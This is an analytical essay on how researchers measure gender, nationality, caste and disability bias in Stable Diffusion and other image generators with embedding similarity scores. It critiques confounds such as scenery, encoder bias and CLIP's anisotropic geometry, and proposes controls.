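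Differences in how varied the pictures were don't explain the split, because Egypt, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea had some of the least varied pictures and still scored low. The tendency to show men doesn't explain it either, because the split also appears when every prompt names a gender. For example, "woman" scored 0.74 with "woman from the USA" and 0.32 with "woman from Papua New Guinea".

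Some countries were also much closer than others to the prompt for their continent. "Person from Oceania" scored 0.77 with Australia, 0.74 with New Zealand and 0.31 with Papua New Guinea. "Person from Asia" scored 0.73 with China and 0.72 with Japan, but 0.49 with India and 0.42 with Bangladesh. For Africa, four of the five countries scored between 0.68 and 0.73, and Egypt scored 0.30. The closest country was not always Western, and population size did not predict well which country it would be.

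Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that Stable Diffusion depicts a person as a light-skinned Western man. They infer this from two separate comparisons, one of "person" with "man" and one of "person" with "person from the USA". They didn't compare "person" with "man from the USA" and "woman from the USA". The conclusion is still plausible, because "person from the USA" was closer to "man from the USA" than to "woman from the USA". However, the evidence for "Western" is much stronger than the evidence for "man".

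### The same noise with one word changed

All of these scores come from prompts requesting a front-facing photo, and each image was generated from different random noise. Wu and colleagues tested the gender question with tighter controls, using their matched triplets of images, which share a seed and have prompts that differ only in the gender word.

Most of the prompts came from four collections of picture captions, limited to captions that contain "person" or "people" and no other word for a human being. A fifth set consists of sentences that ChatGPT wrote about people at work, to which "male" or "female" was added. The five sets contain about 73,000 triplets in total. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, all from 2022, generated the images.

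For version 2.1 and the GCC captions, which come from the web, the neutral images were closer to the masculine ones by 0.015 with CLIP and by 0.039 with DINO, an encoder trained on images without captions.

The other caption sets complicate this result. The paper describes the masculine lean as consistent across all datasets and models. The full results appear in an extended version, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, and they don't bear that out for CLIP. These are the figures for version 2.1, with the higher score of each pair in bold:

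| Source of the prompts | Triplets | CLIP: feminine | CLIP: masculine | DINO: feminine | DINO: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 418 | 0.805 | **0.820** | 0.527 | **0.566** |
| COCO | 51,219 | **0.858** | 0.853 | 0.556 | **0.575** |
| TextCaps | 4,041 | 0.752 | **0.773** | 0.492 | **0.524** |
| Flickr30k | 16,507 | **0.823** | 0.813 | 0.544 | **0.555** |
| Professions | 811 | 0.856 | **0.870** | 0.521 | **0.548** |

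With CLIP, the neutral pictures are closer to the feminine ones for COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captions for everyday photographs. This also happens in versions 1.4 and 2.0, so the CLIP results contradict the claim in six of the 15 combinations of caption set and version. The differences in those six are small, from 0.0004 to 0.010, while in the other nine the neutral pictures are closer to the masculine ones by 0.011 to 0.021. But COCO and Flickr30k contain 93% of the triplets. If Wu and colleagues had used only CLIP, as Ghosh and Caliskan did, their result would have been mixed.

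With DINO, the neutral pictures are closer to the masculine ones in all 15 combinations. The same is true with ResNet-50, an older image network. The evidence for a lean towards men in everyday scenes therefore comes mainly from encoders other than CLIP. Explaining why CLIP differs would require knowing which features of a picture each encoder represents, and these averages don't show that.

Wu and colleagues also used version 2.0 to generate a triplet from each of 1,000 seeds for a single caption, "person looks at the falling balloons at the conclusion". The neutral images had a CLIP similarity of 0.844 to the feminine images and 0.864 to the masculine ones, and the DINO similarities were 0.557 and 0.625. For this caption, at least, the lean toward masculine images wasn't due to a lucky choice of seeds.

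### Before the picture and inside it

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the lean appears before any image is generated. They compared the vectors that Stable Diffusion's text encoder produces from the prompts, which differ by one word. For version 2.1 and the GCC captions, the neutral prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.980 with the feminine prompts and 0.982 with the masculine ones. For version 1.4, which has a different text encoder, the averages were 0.909 and 0.931. The researchers concluded that the bias starts in the text embedding and persists through the rest of the process.

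The claim that the lean in the pictures comes from the text embeddings is probably too strong. In the profession set, the text embeddings from versions 2.0 and 2.1 show almost no lean, with similarities of 0.85784 for feminine and 0.85783 for masculine. The pictures still lean towards men, by 0.014 with CLIP and 0.027 with DINO in version 2.1. So pictures can lean towards men even when the overall similarity of the text embeddings does not. A lean in the text embeddings may still contribute where it exists, but a correlation between two stages doesn't show that the earlier one caused the later one.

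More direct evidence links vectors inside a generator to the gender of the people it draws. *Decoding Diffusion* found this link for gender-neutral descriptions, and *SCALEX* (2025) reports the same pattern. *SCALEX* ranked descriptions such as "bald with a well-groomed beard" on the male side and longer, textured hairstyles on the female side. These phrases avoid gender words but still suggest a gender, so the finding applies less clearly to the word "person" alone.

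Wu and colleagues also compared the objects in the pictures. They used an automatic detector to make a vector of counts for each picture, with one number per type of object, and took the cosine between the vectors of matched pictures, as they had with the embeddings. For version 2.1 and the GCC captions, the cosine was 0.380 between neutral and feminine pictures and 0.419 between neutral and masculine ones. The masculine figure is higher in all 15 combinations, including those where CLIP's scores are higher for the feminine pictures.

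To see which objects differ, they gave each a score from 0 (it appears only in feminine pictures) to 1 (only in masculine ones). With equal numbers of prompts, the score is simply the object's count in masculine pictures divided by its count in both. Some results for version 2.0 and the Flickr30k captions:

- Clothing divides most sharply, with bow ties at 1 and bikinis at 0.01.
- Baseball teams score 0.91 and golfers 0.86.
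- Families score 0.11, children 0.31 and salads 0.22.

Except in COCO, objects named in the prompt mostly appeared at similar rates for all three versions of a caption. The versions differed in the details Stable Diffusion added that weren't in the prompt. For example, a caption about a picnic produces a picnic in all three versions, but the gender word affects the clothes and the surroundings.

Wu and colleagues checked the detector on 100 pictures by looking for each noun in the prompt. The noun it most often missed when people could see it was "woman", with ten cases. If the detector also misses women in the pictures from neutral prompts, its counts may not be equally reliable for men and women. This is a reason for caution about small differences in the object scores, but it is unlikely to explain the result for salads.

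### What the two studies support together

Wu and colleagues controlled for the starting noise and the scene, which Ghosh and Caliskan did not. With Ghosh and Caliskan's 50 random seeds per prompt, the "man" set might happen to contain more plain backgrounds or closer crops than the "woman" set, and some of the gap of 0.05 could be luck. In a matched triplet, unusual starting noise affects both comparisons. Ghosh and Caliskan's result could also depend on the phrase "a front-facing photo", while Wu and colleagues averaged over hundreds or thousands of different situations.

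Some of the prompts are strange, however, because GCC replaces names with general words, which produces captions like "the wedding reception was organized and managed by person". Few users would type that, and it is unclear what a generator should draw for it. Ghosh and Caliskan's prompt and random seeds are much closer to ordinary use.

The two designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Chance differences in noise can't easily explain the matched results, and the portrait results can't be due to odd captions. It is reasonable to conclude that the 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion tended to respond to neutral prompts with pictures that resembled masculine pictures more than feminine ones, both in portraits and in many everyday scenes.

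That conclusion covers only the direction of the lean, because the gaps of 0.05 and 0.015 measure different things and can't be combined to estimate its strength. Both results could also occur without a male majority if "woman" changes a picture more than "man" does, for example by adding a distinctive dress or pose. The object scores suggest that gender words do change clothing and surroundings, so this may be what happened. If so, the results would still show something about how the generator depicts women, but not that it mostly draws men.

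Neither study adds much about people outside these two categories. Wu and colleagues list studying only two genders as a limitation, so their matched design has no result to compare with Ghosh and Caliskan's low scores for "person of nonbinary gender".

### Newer generators

Nobody appears to have published the same comparison of "person", "man" and "woman" for the generators of 2025 and 2026. Newer gender audits tend to classify the people in the images instead, as Balestri did for Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. More recent similarity results exist for nationality, disability and attractiveness.

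On nationality, *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1. The prompts covered people, food, buildings and other subjects, and named either one of six countries or no country. The study compared countries by how their pictures clustered, rather than by average cosine. For each generator, it reduced every picture's CLIP embedding to two numbers, sorted the pictures into clusters, and recorded the share of each country's pictures in each cluster. Two countries with similar shares got a high proximity score.

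Images for the USA and images with no country specified were the most similar pair, with an average cosine similarity of 0.892 (95% confidence interval 0.844 to 0.931). China and Korea came next at 0.888. The results varied little between the five generators, so Ghosh and Caliskan's regional finding seems to have persisted after Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The 0.892 isn't a cosine, so comparing it with the 0.77 from 2023 doesn't show that the lean towards the USA has grown. The USA was also the only Western country of the six (the others were China, India, Kenya, Korea and Nigeria), and images for France or Australia might have been just as close to the images for no country. In all five generators, the images for the USA and for no country both tended towards modern rather than traditional subjects, so some of the closeness may come from modern clothes and buildings, which aren't unique to the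 USA.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, used the method closest to Ghosh and Caliskan's. In July 2025 they made 100 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3, both from 2023. They compared the pictures of "a person with a disability" with those of a blind person, a deaf person and a person with mobility impairment. In both generators, the pictures of "a person with a disability" were most similar to those of people with mobility impairment, and this tendency was stronger in Stable Diffusion XL.

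Tian and colleagues summarised the lean by taking the similarity to one category and subtracting the average similarity to the others. A positive result means that the pictures from the general prompt look more like that category than like the others. The researchers treat the scores as a relative indicator, since a picture's colours and lighting also affect its embedding. For disability, the scores are supported by an earlier statistical study of four generators, which they cite. It found that the pictures showed disabled people as wheelchair users disproportionately often. The comparison of "person" with "man" has no such count to support its scores.

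A neutral prompt can leave out attractiveness as well as gender or nationality. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 to generate faces from prompts with and without words such as "attractive" or "unattractive". In CLIP embeddings, women's faces generated without these words were closer to the faces from "attractive" prompts, while men's were closer to those from "unattractive" prompts. A generator that drew equal numbers of men and women for "a person" could still have different defaults for how they look.

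## Does the gap come from the people, the scenery or the encoder?

An image embedding reflects the whole picture, including the clothes, the lighting, the background and anyone else in the frame. So when two prompt groups get a low similarity score, the generator may have drawn different people, or similar people in different places. The encoder may also represent one group in a way that lowers the score. Ghosh's caste study is useful for trying to separate these explanations because Ghosh recorded what the pictures contained as well as how they scored.

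Caste is a hereditary social ranking with historical ties to occupation. Brahmins, Kshatriyas and Vaishyas are the high castes. Shudras rank below them, and Dalits (whom others used to call "untouchables") and Adivasis (Indigenous peoples) fall outside the ranking. In January 2024, Ghosh used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 100 pictures from the prompt "a front-facing image of a person from India", and 100 more from each of eight prompts with a caste label before "person". A second series added "at work" to all nine prompts. The scores compare each labelled set with the unlabelled set from the same series:

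| Label | Portraits | "At work" |
|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Ghosh concludes that Stable Diffusion's default Indian person is high-caste, although high castes make up only 48% of the population by the census figure in the study. But the portraits differ in much more than the people:

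- The pictures for "person from India" and the high-caste labels show faces against blurred or neutral backgrounds.
- The low-caste and Shudra pictures often show shirtless people from the chest or waist up, with farmland or mud houses behind them. In the Shudra set, 19% of the pictures are in greyscale.
- The Adivasi pictures also have rural backgrounds, and many of the people wear face paint or bright neckwear.
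- In the Dalit set, 81% of the pictures show groups of people, often apparently at a protest or march, and 81% contain the colour blue. Ghosh links the blue to the party that the Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar founded, and to later Dalit protests.

### One score for several differences

An auditor who has only the cosine score can't tell whether the person changed or the background did. Suppose an encoder represents each picture with only four numbers, the first two for two kinds of person and the last two for a plain wall and a field. A neutral picture, showing the first kind of person in front of a wall, is (1, 0, 1, 0). The same person in a field is (1, 0, 0, 1), and the other kind of person in front of the wall is (0, 1, 1, 0). Both have a cosine of 0.5 with the neutral picture.

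Real encoders make this harder because their numbers are unlabeled, and a single number can respond to several things. The features also occur together. A group and something blue each appear in 81% of the Dalit pictures, so at least 62% of the pictures contain both. The average doesn't show how pictures with only one of the two features would have scored.

Ghosh treats the crowds as clear evidence of why the Dalit score is so low, but says only that the greyscale pictures might explain why the Shudra score (0.59) is lower than the low-caste score (0.63). If the Shudra pictures in colour also averaged 0.63, the greyscale ones would have to average about 0.42 to bring the whole set down to 0.59. That is possible, and anyone with the pictures could check it by averaging the two kinds separately. They could also convert every picture in the study to greyscale and encode them all again, since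 any gap that remained couldn't come from colour.

In the "at work" series, the Dalit pictures show one person each but still contain a lot of blue. The Dalit score is 0.21 below the Adivasi score among the portraits, but only 0.02 below it at work. Because the gap almost disappears without the crowds even though the blue remains, the crowds and the protest scenes around them probably caused most of it. This comparison doesn't isolate their effect, since "at work" also changes what everyone is doing, including the people in the neutral pictures.

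In the same series, what people are doing seems to matter more than what is behind them. The neutral pictures show offices, while most of the high-caste sets mainly show walls or more rural settings, but the high-caste scores stay between 0.67 and 0.76. In 77–81% of these pictures, someone is sitting and using a laptop or a notebook. Nobody does this in the 400 pictures for the low-caste, Shudra, Adivasi and Dalit labels, where people instead lay bricks, carry water, stack logs or sweep streets.

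The high scores may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If the word "Kshatriya" has little effect on the picture, the score will be high whatever caste the generator depicts by default. A comparison with an irrelevant label, such as "left-handed person from India", would help test this. If that label also scored about 0.76, the high-caste scores would show only that those labels change the picture little. This would still fit part of Ghosh's argument, that high-caste people appear to have no caste while others are visibly marked by theirs. It would be weaker support for the claim that the people in the neutral pictures are high-caste, because a face against a blurred background can't establish a person's caste.

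### Scenery can be the stereotype

The farmland is a confounder for someone who wants to know which people a generator draws by default, because it varies along with the group and affects the score. But if the question is how the generator depicts Dalit or Shudra people, the farmland is part of that depiction.

Ghosh considers the objection that these pictures are accurate. Most caste-oppressed people in India do live in rural areas and practise agriculture, but accuracy doesn't easily explain why none of the 800 pictures for the low-caste, Shudra, Adivasi and Dalit labels shows anyone with visible signs of wealth, or even a collared shirt. If only one in a hundred of these people would wear a collared shirt in a picture, a generator that matched this rate would produce 800 independent pictures without a collar about three times in 10,000. Ghosh calls the result both stereotyping and erasure,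 because it presents these groups as poor and leaves out everyone who isn't.

The Dalit prompt produces crowds even though it asks for one person. The other 17 prompts also ask for one person, and they produce one in almost every picture. Ghosh argues that showing Dalits mainly as protesters denies them individuality and could feed the complaint that they protest too much. Cropping every picture to a single face would make the comparison of faces fairer but would remove the study's most serious finding, so it makes sense to report scores for the whole pictures as well as any cropped ones.

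Researchers can investigate where such scenery comes from using cross-attention, a mechanism in Stable Diffusion that connects the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. Wu and colleagues used these connections to sort the objects in their pictures. In their example, the prompt describes young women having a picnic at a park. The picture includes a basket and grass, neither of which the prompt mentions. The basket appears in the region connected to "picnic", but the grass has no strong connection to any word.

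Both kinds of unmentioned object differed significantly by gender in all five caption sets. The same method could test whether the crowds lie in regions connected to the word "Dalit". If they do, that would be better evidence of an association with the word than the score is.

### Changing one thing about a face

In generated portraits, expression, light and background all vary at once. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* avoids this with CausalFace, a set of 18,000 synthetic faces in which one attribute changes at a time. Each of 100 random faces appears as a man and as a woman of Asian, Black and White appearance, and these six versions are otherwise as alike as possible. Each version has 29 variations in age, smile, lighting or head angle. Nine people rated each attribute in every picture to check that the changes had worked and that the face still looked like the same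 person.

The researchers compared these faces with descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person". The adjectives came from two psychological theories of how people judge one another. They measured the effect of an attribute by taking pairs of pictures that differed only in that attribute and recording how far apart their scores were. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of eight groups of adjectives.

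Smiling changed the scores more than age did. Lighting changed them about as much as age (the difference was not statistically significant, p = 0.06). The largest changes came from switching to a different individual of the same race, gender and age, with the same expression, lighting and pose. So one set of portraits could score differently from another because its people smile more, or just because it shows different individuals.

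These experiments compare pictures with words, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to comparisons between pictures. But the experiments do show that CLIP's embeddings respond to smiles and lighting. They may understate how much, since each score measures change only in the direction of certain words. Two pictures can have the same similarity to "a friendly person" and still be far apart in other directions.

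The researchers also had to deal with a bias in their baseline. Even with the plain prompt "a photo of a person", Asian women scored significantly higher than every other group and Black men significantly lower. They therefore subtracted each picture's score with the plain prompt from its score with the adjective:

$$\Delta\cos(i,d)=\cos(i,t_d)-\cos(i,t_\varnothing)$$

Here *i* is the picture's embedding, $t_d$ is the embedding of the text with the adjective, and $t_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the same text without it. The researchers averaged over several wordings. Suppose one picture scores 0.26 with "a friendly person" and 0.25 with "a person", and another scores 0.24 and 0.21. The first has the higher raw score, but adding "friendly" raises its score by only 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the second. In the study, the scores within each group were less spread out after the subtraction,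 so some of the variation had come from how well each picture matched "a person" in general.

The similarity gap also removes what two scores have in common. In the caste study, however, the crowds are in only one of the comparison sets, so their effect remains in the gap of 0.40 (the high-caste score minus the Dalit score).

### The encoder has associations of its own

CLIP picked up some social associations from its training data. In the CausalFace experiments, images of Black women had the lowest similarity of any group to words for competence when the women smiled least, and the highest when they smiled most. This similarity also fell with age for White and Black women, more steeply for Black women, but stayed roughly level for men.

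The age patterns for Black women did not appear in two sets of real photographs. The researchers think uncontrolled expressions, lighting and poses hid them. Something about CausalFace's synthetic faces may have produced the patterns instead, although CausalFace resembled the real photographs on six broader statistics, including the average similarity scores.

CLIP also matches pictures with captions more accurately for some groups of people than for others. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, tested it on 4,614 web pictures of people. The correct caption was among CLIP's ten best matches for 63.1% of pictures of men and 59.1% of pictures of women. By age, the rate was 74.0% for babies and children and 55.9% for adults aged 30 to 64. It was 62.3% for people with darker skin and 59.9% for people with lighter skin, a difference that Garcia and colleagues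 suggest arises because captions rarely mention light skin.

None of this directly shows that a comparison between two generated pictures is biased. Wolfe and Caliskan's FairFace test is more relevant, because the similarity among real photographs of the same group differed from group to group. This matters because even a balanced set is more similar to the group whose embeddings are more alike. If an encoder places portraits of men closer together than equally varied portraits of women, it creates a gap towards men even if the generator treats both the same.

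Ghosh found the crowds, fields and bricks by looking at the pictures, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.37 has visible causes that don't depend on the encoder, CLIP. The encoder is a much more plausible explanation for a gap of 0.05 between "man" and "woman" when the people in the neutral pictures haven't been counted.

### Does it help that the generator uses CLIP too?

Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that CLIP is biased but argue that it is appropriate here because Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the same embeddings. They conclude that their results reflect biases in Stable Diffusion rather than in CLIP. Ghosh repeats this argument in the caste study and adds that a different encoder would have its own biases.

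However, the generator uses CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, while the audit uses CLIP's image encoder to compare the pictures. Stable Diffusion encodes pictures with an autoencoder that isn't part of CLIP. According to Stability AI's model description, *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, the autoencoder compresses each training picture to an eighth of its width and height, and the generator learns to work with these compressed versions.

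The versions don't match either. Ghosh and Caliskan name CLIP ViT-L/14 as the generator's text encoder. Wu and colleagues report that version 1.4 uses this encoder, while versions 2.0 and 2.1 use OpenCLIP ViT-H, a separately trained model of the same kind. Stability AI's release announcement, *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), confirms that the version 2 models have a new text encoder from LAION, the group behind the LAION image datasets.

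Ghosh and Caliskan don't specify which image encoder they used for the similarity scores. If it was one of OpenAI's, it wasn't trained alongside the generator's text encoder. Both would still have learned from similar web data in a similar way, so they may well have similar biases, but their embeddings would differ.

Even a perfect match wouldn't answer the objection, because the generator's text encoder and the image encoder used to audit it could share a bias. If the text encoder associates "person" with men, the generator may draw too many men, which would be a real bias in its pictures. But if the matching image encoder also places a balanced set of pictures closer to "man", the audit would report a bias where there was none. An auditor couldn't distinguish these cases from a high "man" score alone.

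In Wu and colleagues' results for the GCC captions, the CLIP scores lean towards the masculine pictures by 0.014 in version 1.4, 0.020 in version 2.0 and 0.015 in version 2.1. The lean is about the same whether the generator uses CLIP's text encoder or OpenCLIP's. The versions differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that a shared encoder creates the lean or makes the measurement more trustworthy.

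Ghosh is right that another encoder would have its own biases, which is a good reason to use several. Encoders with different biases are unlikely to agree by accident, so the fact that the masculine lean in everyday scenes appears with both DINO and ResNet-50 is a better defence than the shared-encoder argument. For Ghosh and Caliskan's portraits, the best defence is that their own ratings by eye matched the scores.

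### Controls that would separate the explanations

No single control separates the effects of the people, the scenery and the encoder, but several together can. The table gives the result that would be most informative for each control. For the first three controls, the auditor applies the same treatment to every prompt group, including the neutral one.

| Control | Informative result | What this rules out |
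|---|---|---|
| Crop every picture to the face | The gap remains | Backgrounds, crowds and most clothing as the whole cause |
| Remove the background but keep the person | The gap remains | The setting as the whole cause |
| Name the same setting in every prompt | The gap remains | The generator's usual setting for each group as the whole cause |
| Use several unrelated encoders | All of them give the same direction | A peculiarity of one encoder |
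| Measure real photographs, half of men and half of women | There is no gap | An encoder that favours one gender in such photographs |

A face crop has to be tight to remove most of the clothing and background. The CausalFace researchers cropped their pictures from 512 to 432 pixels on each side to reduce the influence of both, but this still left 71% of the area. They also found that smiling faces differed slightly in brightness, and correcting for this had only minor effects on the scores. Some smaller differences remained. For example, the backgrounds were lightest for the Asian faces and darkest for the White ones. The researchers built their set to avoid such differences, so they are probably larger in ordinary generated portraits.

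Cropping also leaves in the smile and the lighting, which mattered in the same experiments. An auditor could sort the crops by expression and compare only faces with the same expression. The Dalit pictures are harder to crop because someone has to choose which face in the crowd to keep, and the faces may be small and blurred.

Removing the background keeps the clothes and posture, so the shirtless Shudra portraits would still look quite different from the neutral ones. If the auditor instead blanks out the people and the backgrounds alone still rank the castes in the same order, the scenery is enough to produce the ranking. Either edit leaves a blank area that will also affect the embedding. A crowd leaves a different shape from a single head, which could create a new difference between the groups.

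Naming a setting in every prompt, such as "in front of a plain grey wall", keeps the composition more constant than sharing a random seed, because changing one word can rearrange the picture even when the seed is the same. Wu and colleagues found that named objects mostly appear at similar rates across genders, which suggests that this should work fairly well, and they recommend naming more objects to users who want control over a picture. However, a comparison with a named setting doesn't measure what the generator draws by default. If Dalit people then looked much like anyone else, the generator would be able to draw them as individuals, but it would still show crowds to users who didn't mention a wall.

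Comparing several encoders helps test whether the gap comes from CLIP, but they can all agree because they are responding to the background. Separating people from scenery also requires cropping or editing the pictures. The encoders should be trained in different ways. CLIP and OpenCLIP learned from captions in much the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between CLIP and DINO.

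An auditor can test the encoder alone by using real photographs. The auditor collects photographs of men, photographs of women and a third set that is half of each, then measures the similarity gap for the third set. If that set is closer to the photographs of men by 0.03, say, then a gap of 0.05 in generated pictures is much weaker evidence that the generator defaults to men. This assumes that the encoder treats generated pictures and photographs alike, which the auditor would need to check.

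Garcia and colleagues built a collection that could serve this purpose. Three online workers labeled the apparent age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity of 35,347 people in web pictures. They saw only a crop of each person, so that the surroundings wouldn't influence them. All three agreed on gender for 92.5% of the people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.89 for gender, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for six skin types. Agreement on skin tone rose to 0.59 with only "lighter" and "darker" as options. The control is therefore more reliable for gender than for ethnicity or skin tone.

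Scenery can also affect comparisons between real photographs. The workers labelled 42.8% of the women as posing and 5.1% as doing sports, compared with 21.0% and 26.9% of the men. A balanced set could therefore differ by gender because more of the men are on a pitch. The auditor would have to match the photographs by activity or crop them as well.

Researchers can also count the people in the images instead of using an encoder. Garcia and colleagues labelled 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by hand and found that prompts with neutral language produced 47.4% men and 35.5% women. The sample is small and comes from an old version, and it doesn't establish what version 2.1 drew for "a person". But these figures can't come from an association in CLIP's image encoder, although the labellers may have had their own assumptions.

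Labelling caste by eye wouldn't work, because there is no single way that a Dalit or Brahmin person looks. A set of real photographs would have to rely on people stating their caste, and Ghosh warns that disclosure can expose them to discrimination and violence. An auditor can still compare backgrounds, crowds and clothing without knowing anyone's caste.

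## What does a score of 0.4 or 0.8 mean?

Even when the scenery is under control, a reader still has to decide whether 0.64 is a high score. Ghosh and Caliskan tried to help by reporting which cosines went most often with each of the five labels in their ratings by eye:

| Label | Cosine similarity | A score in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 0.63 to 0.80 | "person" and "man", 0.64 |
| Somewhat similar | 0.51 to 0.63 | "person" and "woman", 0.59 |
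| Neither similar nor dissimilar | 0.41 to 0.51 | "person" and "person from Latin America", 0.49 |
| Somewhat dissimilar | 0.28 to 0.41 | "person" and "person from Ethiopia", 0.34 |
| Very dissimilar | 0 to 0.28 | "woman from Oceania" and "woman from Papua New Guinea", 0.23 |

By these labels, the "person" pictures are very similar to the "man" pictures and only somewhat similar to the "woman" pictures. The labels make this difference look larger than it is, because the two scores fall just on either side of the 0.63 boundary. With a boundary at 0.65 or 0.58, they would share a label. "Person from Germany" and "man from Germany" score 0.77, which gets the same label as 0.64, although 0.77 and 0.64 are much further apart than the "man" and "woman" scores.

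The top and bottom bands also have problems. The top band stops at 0.80, but five of the published scores are higher, up to 0.86 between "person from Africa" and "man from Africa". The image sets in those five pairs are presumably also very similar. Only two of the 342 published scores are below 0.28, so there is very little evidence for the lowest band.

Ghosh and Caliskan also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

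$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

If chance alone would produce 25% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.84 means the labels agreed 88% of the time. This is high, but the audit doesn't report which two sets of labels it compares, or how many people labelled the pairs. If two people labelled them independently, the kappa is evidence that they judged likeness in much the same way, but it isn't evidence about the cosines.

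If the kappa instead compares the human labels with the bands, it shows that the bands reproduce the labels well. But Ghosh and Caliskan fitted the bands to those same labels, which inflates the agreement. A fairer test would fix the boundaries first and then label pictures from new prompts. The strong correlation they found between labels and scores supports ranking the pairs within this audit, but not using the bands in another audit.

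### Unrelated pictures don't score zero

Wu and colleagues' results for the GCC captions show that the bands transfer poorly from one embedding model to another. For the same neutral and masculine pictures, CLIP's score of 0.820 is above the top of the scale, while DINO's 0.566 falls in the "somewhat similar" band.

The main reason is that encoders don't spread their embeddings evenly around zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that the cosines between pairs of random vectors cluster closer to zero as the number of dimensions grows. With 512 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.04 above or below zero. Embeddings from transformers, the type of network behind most current encoders, have far higher cosines than random vectors plausibly could. In an extreme case from text, Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*,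 found that two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996 in the older language model GPT-2, so even 0.99 is a low score in that model.

*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, by Levi and Gilboa, explains where the offset comes from in CLIP. They studied the 512-number embeddings that ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP, produces for the everyday photographs in COCO, before those embeddings are scaled to length 1. The picture embeddings form a thin, stretched shell that is almost empty inside. (Text embeddings form a second shell, hence the title.) The centre of the picture shell is 0.94 times the shell's typical radius away from zero. Because cosines measure angles from zero, this offset produces CLIP's narrow cone.

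This is enough to predict the score of two unrelated photographs. Write each embedding as the shared centre plus an individual part, and suppose that the individual parts are at right angles to the centre and to one another. The dot product is then the squared length of the centre, and the squared length of each embedding is that plus the squared radius. With a centre at 0.94 radii, the expected cosine is

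$$\frac{0.94^2}{1+0.94^2}\approx0.47$$

which matches the average of 0.47 that Liang and colleagues measured.

A few of the 512 numbers account for most of the offset. Levi and Gilboa simulated this with random vectors by adding 10 to the first number and 5 to each of the next two. By the same calculation, this would give unrelated vectors an average cosine of about 0.23. So a moderate score can come from a few numbers that are large in every picture's embedding and don't help tell pictures apart.

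The common direction also differs from one encoder to another. When Liang and colleagues trained one network from 25 different random initializations, each produced its own cone from the same data. They found the same with other network architectures, so there is no reason to expect two encoders to share a baseline.

### Common subjects score higher with everything

Some pictures have a high cosine with almost any other picture. Levi and Gilboa call this "conformity" and measure it as a picture's average cosine with all the others in a representative collection. In COCO, low-conformity pictures often show unusual people or objects, while high-conformity pictures show scenes that could be anywhere. Conformity correlates almost perfectly (0.9998) with how close a picture's embedding is to the mean vector. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) derives an equivalent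 quantity from the statistics of CLIP's training.

Levi and Gilboa's explanation is that a picture of a common scene also fits some of the other captions in its training batch quite well. Training can't put the picture close to its own caption and far from all the others, so it places it nearer the middle as a compromise. An unusual picture has few competing captions and can go further out. Levi and Gilboa also moved the centre of the picture embeddings towards zero and away from it, and found that CLIP's training loss was lowest near the original position. This suggests that the offset is useful to CLIP and isn't an accident of training.

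A group can therefore score high against the neutral pictures simply because its pictures are ordinary, with CLIP embeddings close to those of most other pictures. A plain headshot against a wall may score higher against almost any picture than a photo of a person in face paint would. Levi and Gilboa noticed that high-conformity pictures often have large uniform backgrounds, though their descriptions of unusual photographs aren't entirely consistent about this.

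Typical similarity scores can also differ between generated pictures and photographs. Levi and Gilboa measured the conformity of pictures that two early generators, Glide and unCLIP, made from COCO captions. Glide's pictures had high conformity, which they attribute to a lack of detail and variety. UnCLIP's conformity was closer to that of real photographs, but neither generator's pictures were as diverse as the photographs.

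These averages give some idea of how much the level moves. All come from versions of CLIP:

| Pictures compared | Average cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, ViT-B/32 | 0.47 | Calculated from Levi and Gilboa |
| Everyday photographs | About 0.3 | *SpLiCE* |
| Photographs of White people's faces | 0.573 | Wolfe and Caliskan |
| Photographs of Indian people's faces | 0.626 | Wolfe and Caliskan |
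| Photographs from the same ImageNet category | About 0.70 | Calculated from Marwood and colleagues |
| Generated pictures of the same category, guidance 2.5 | About 0.76 | Calculated from Marwood and colleagues |
| Generated pictures of the same category, guidance 7.5 | About 0.82 | Calculated from Marwood and colleagues |

The first two rows both use COCO photographs, so their scores probably differ because of the version of CLIP or how the researchers prepared the pictures. The difference is large enough to change what Ghosh and Caliskan's lowest scores mean. Their score of 0.31 between "person" and "person from Papua New Guinea" is about the same as the second row's score for two random photographs. It is below the first row's score, which would make two sets of front-facing portraits less alike than random photographs, and that is hard to believe. Ghosh and Caliskan's encoder or preparation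 probably gave lower scores in general.

The last two rows both come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and differ only in guidance, a setting that controls how closely the generator follows the prompt. The default is 7.5, and an auditor who uses a lower value gets more varied pictures from the same prompt.

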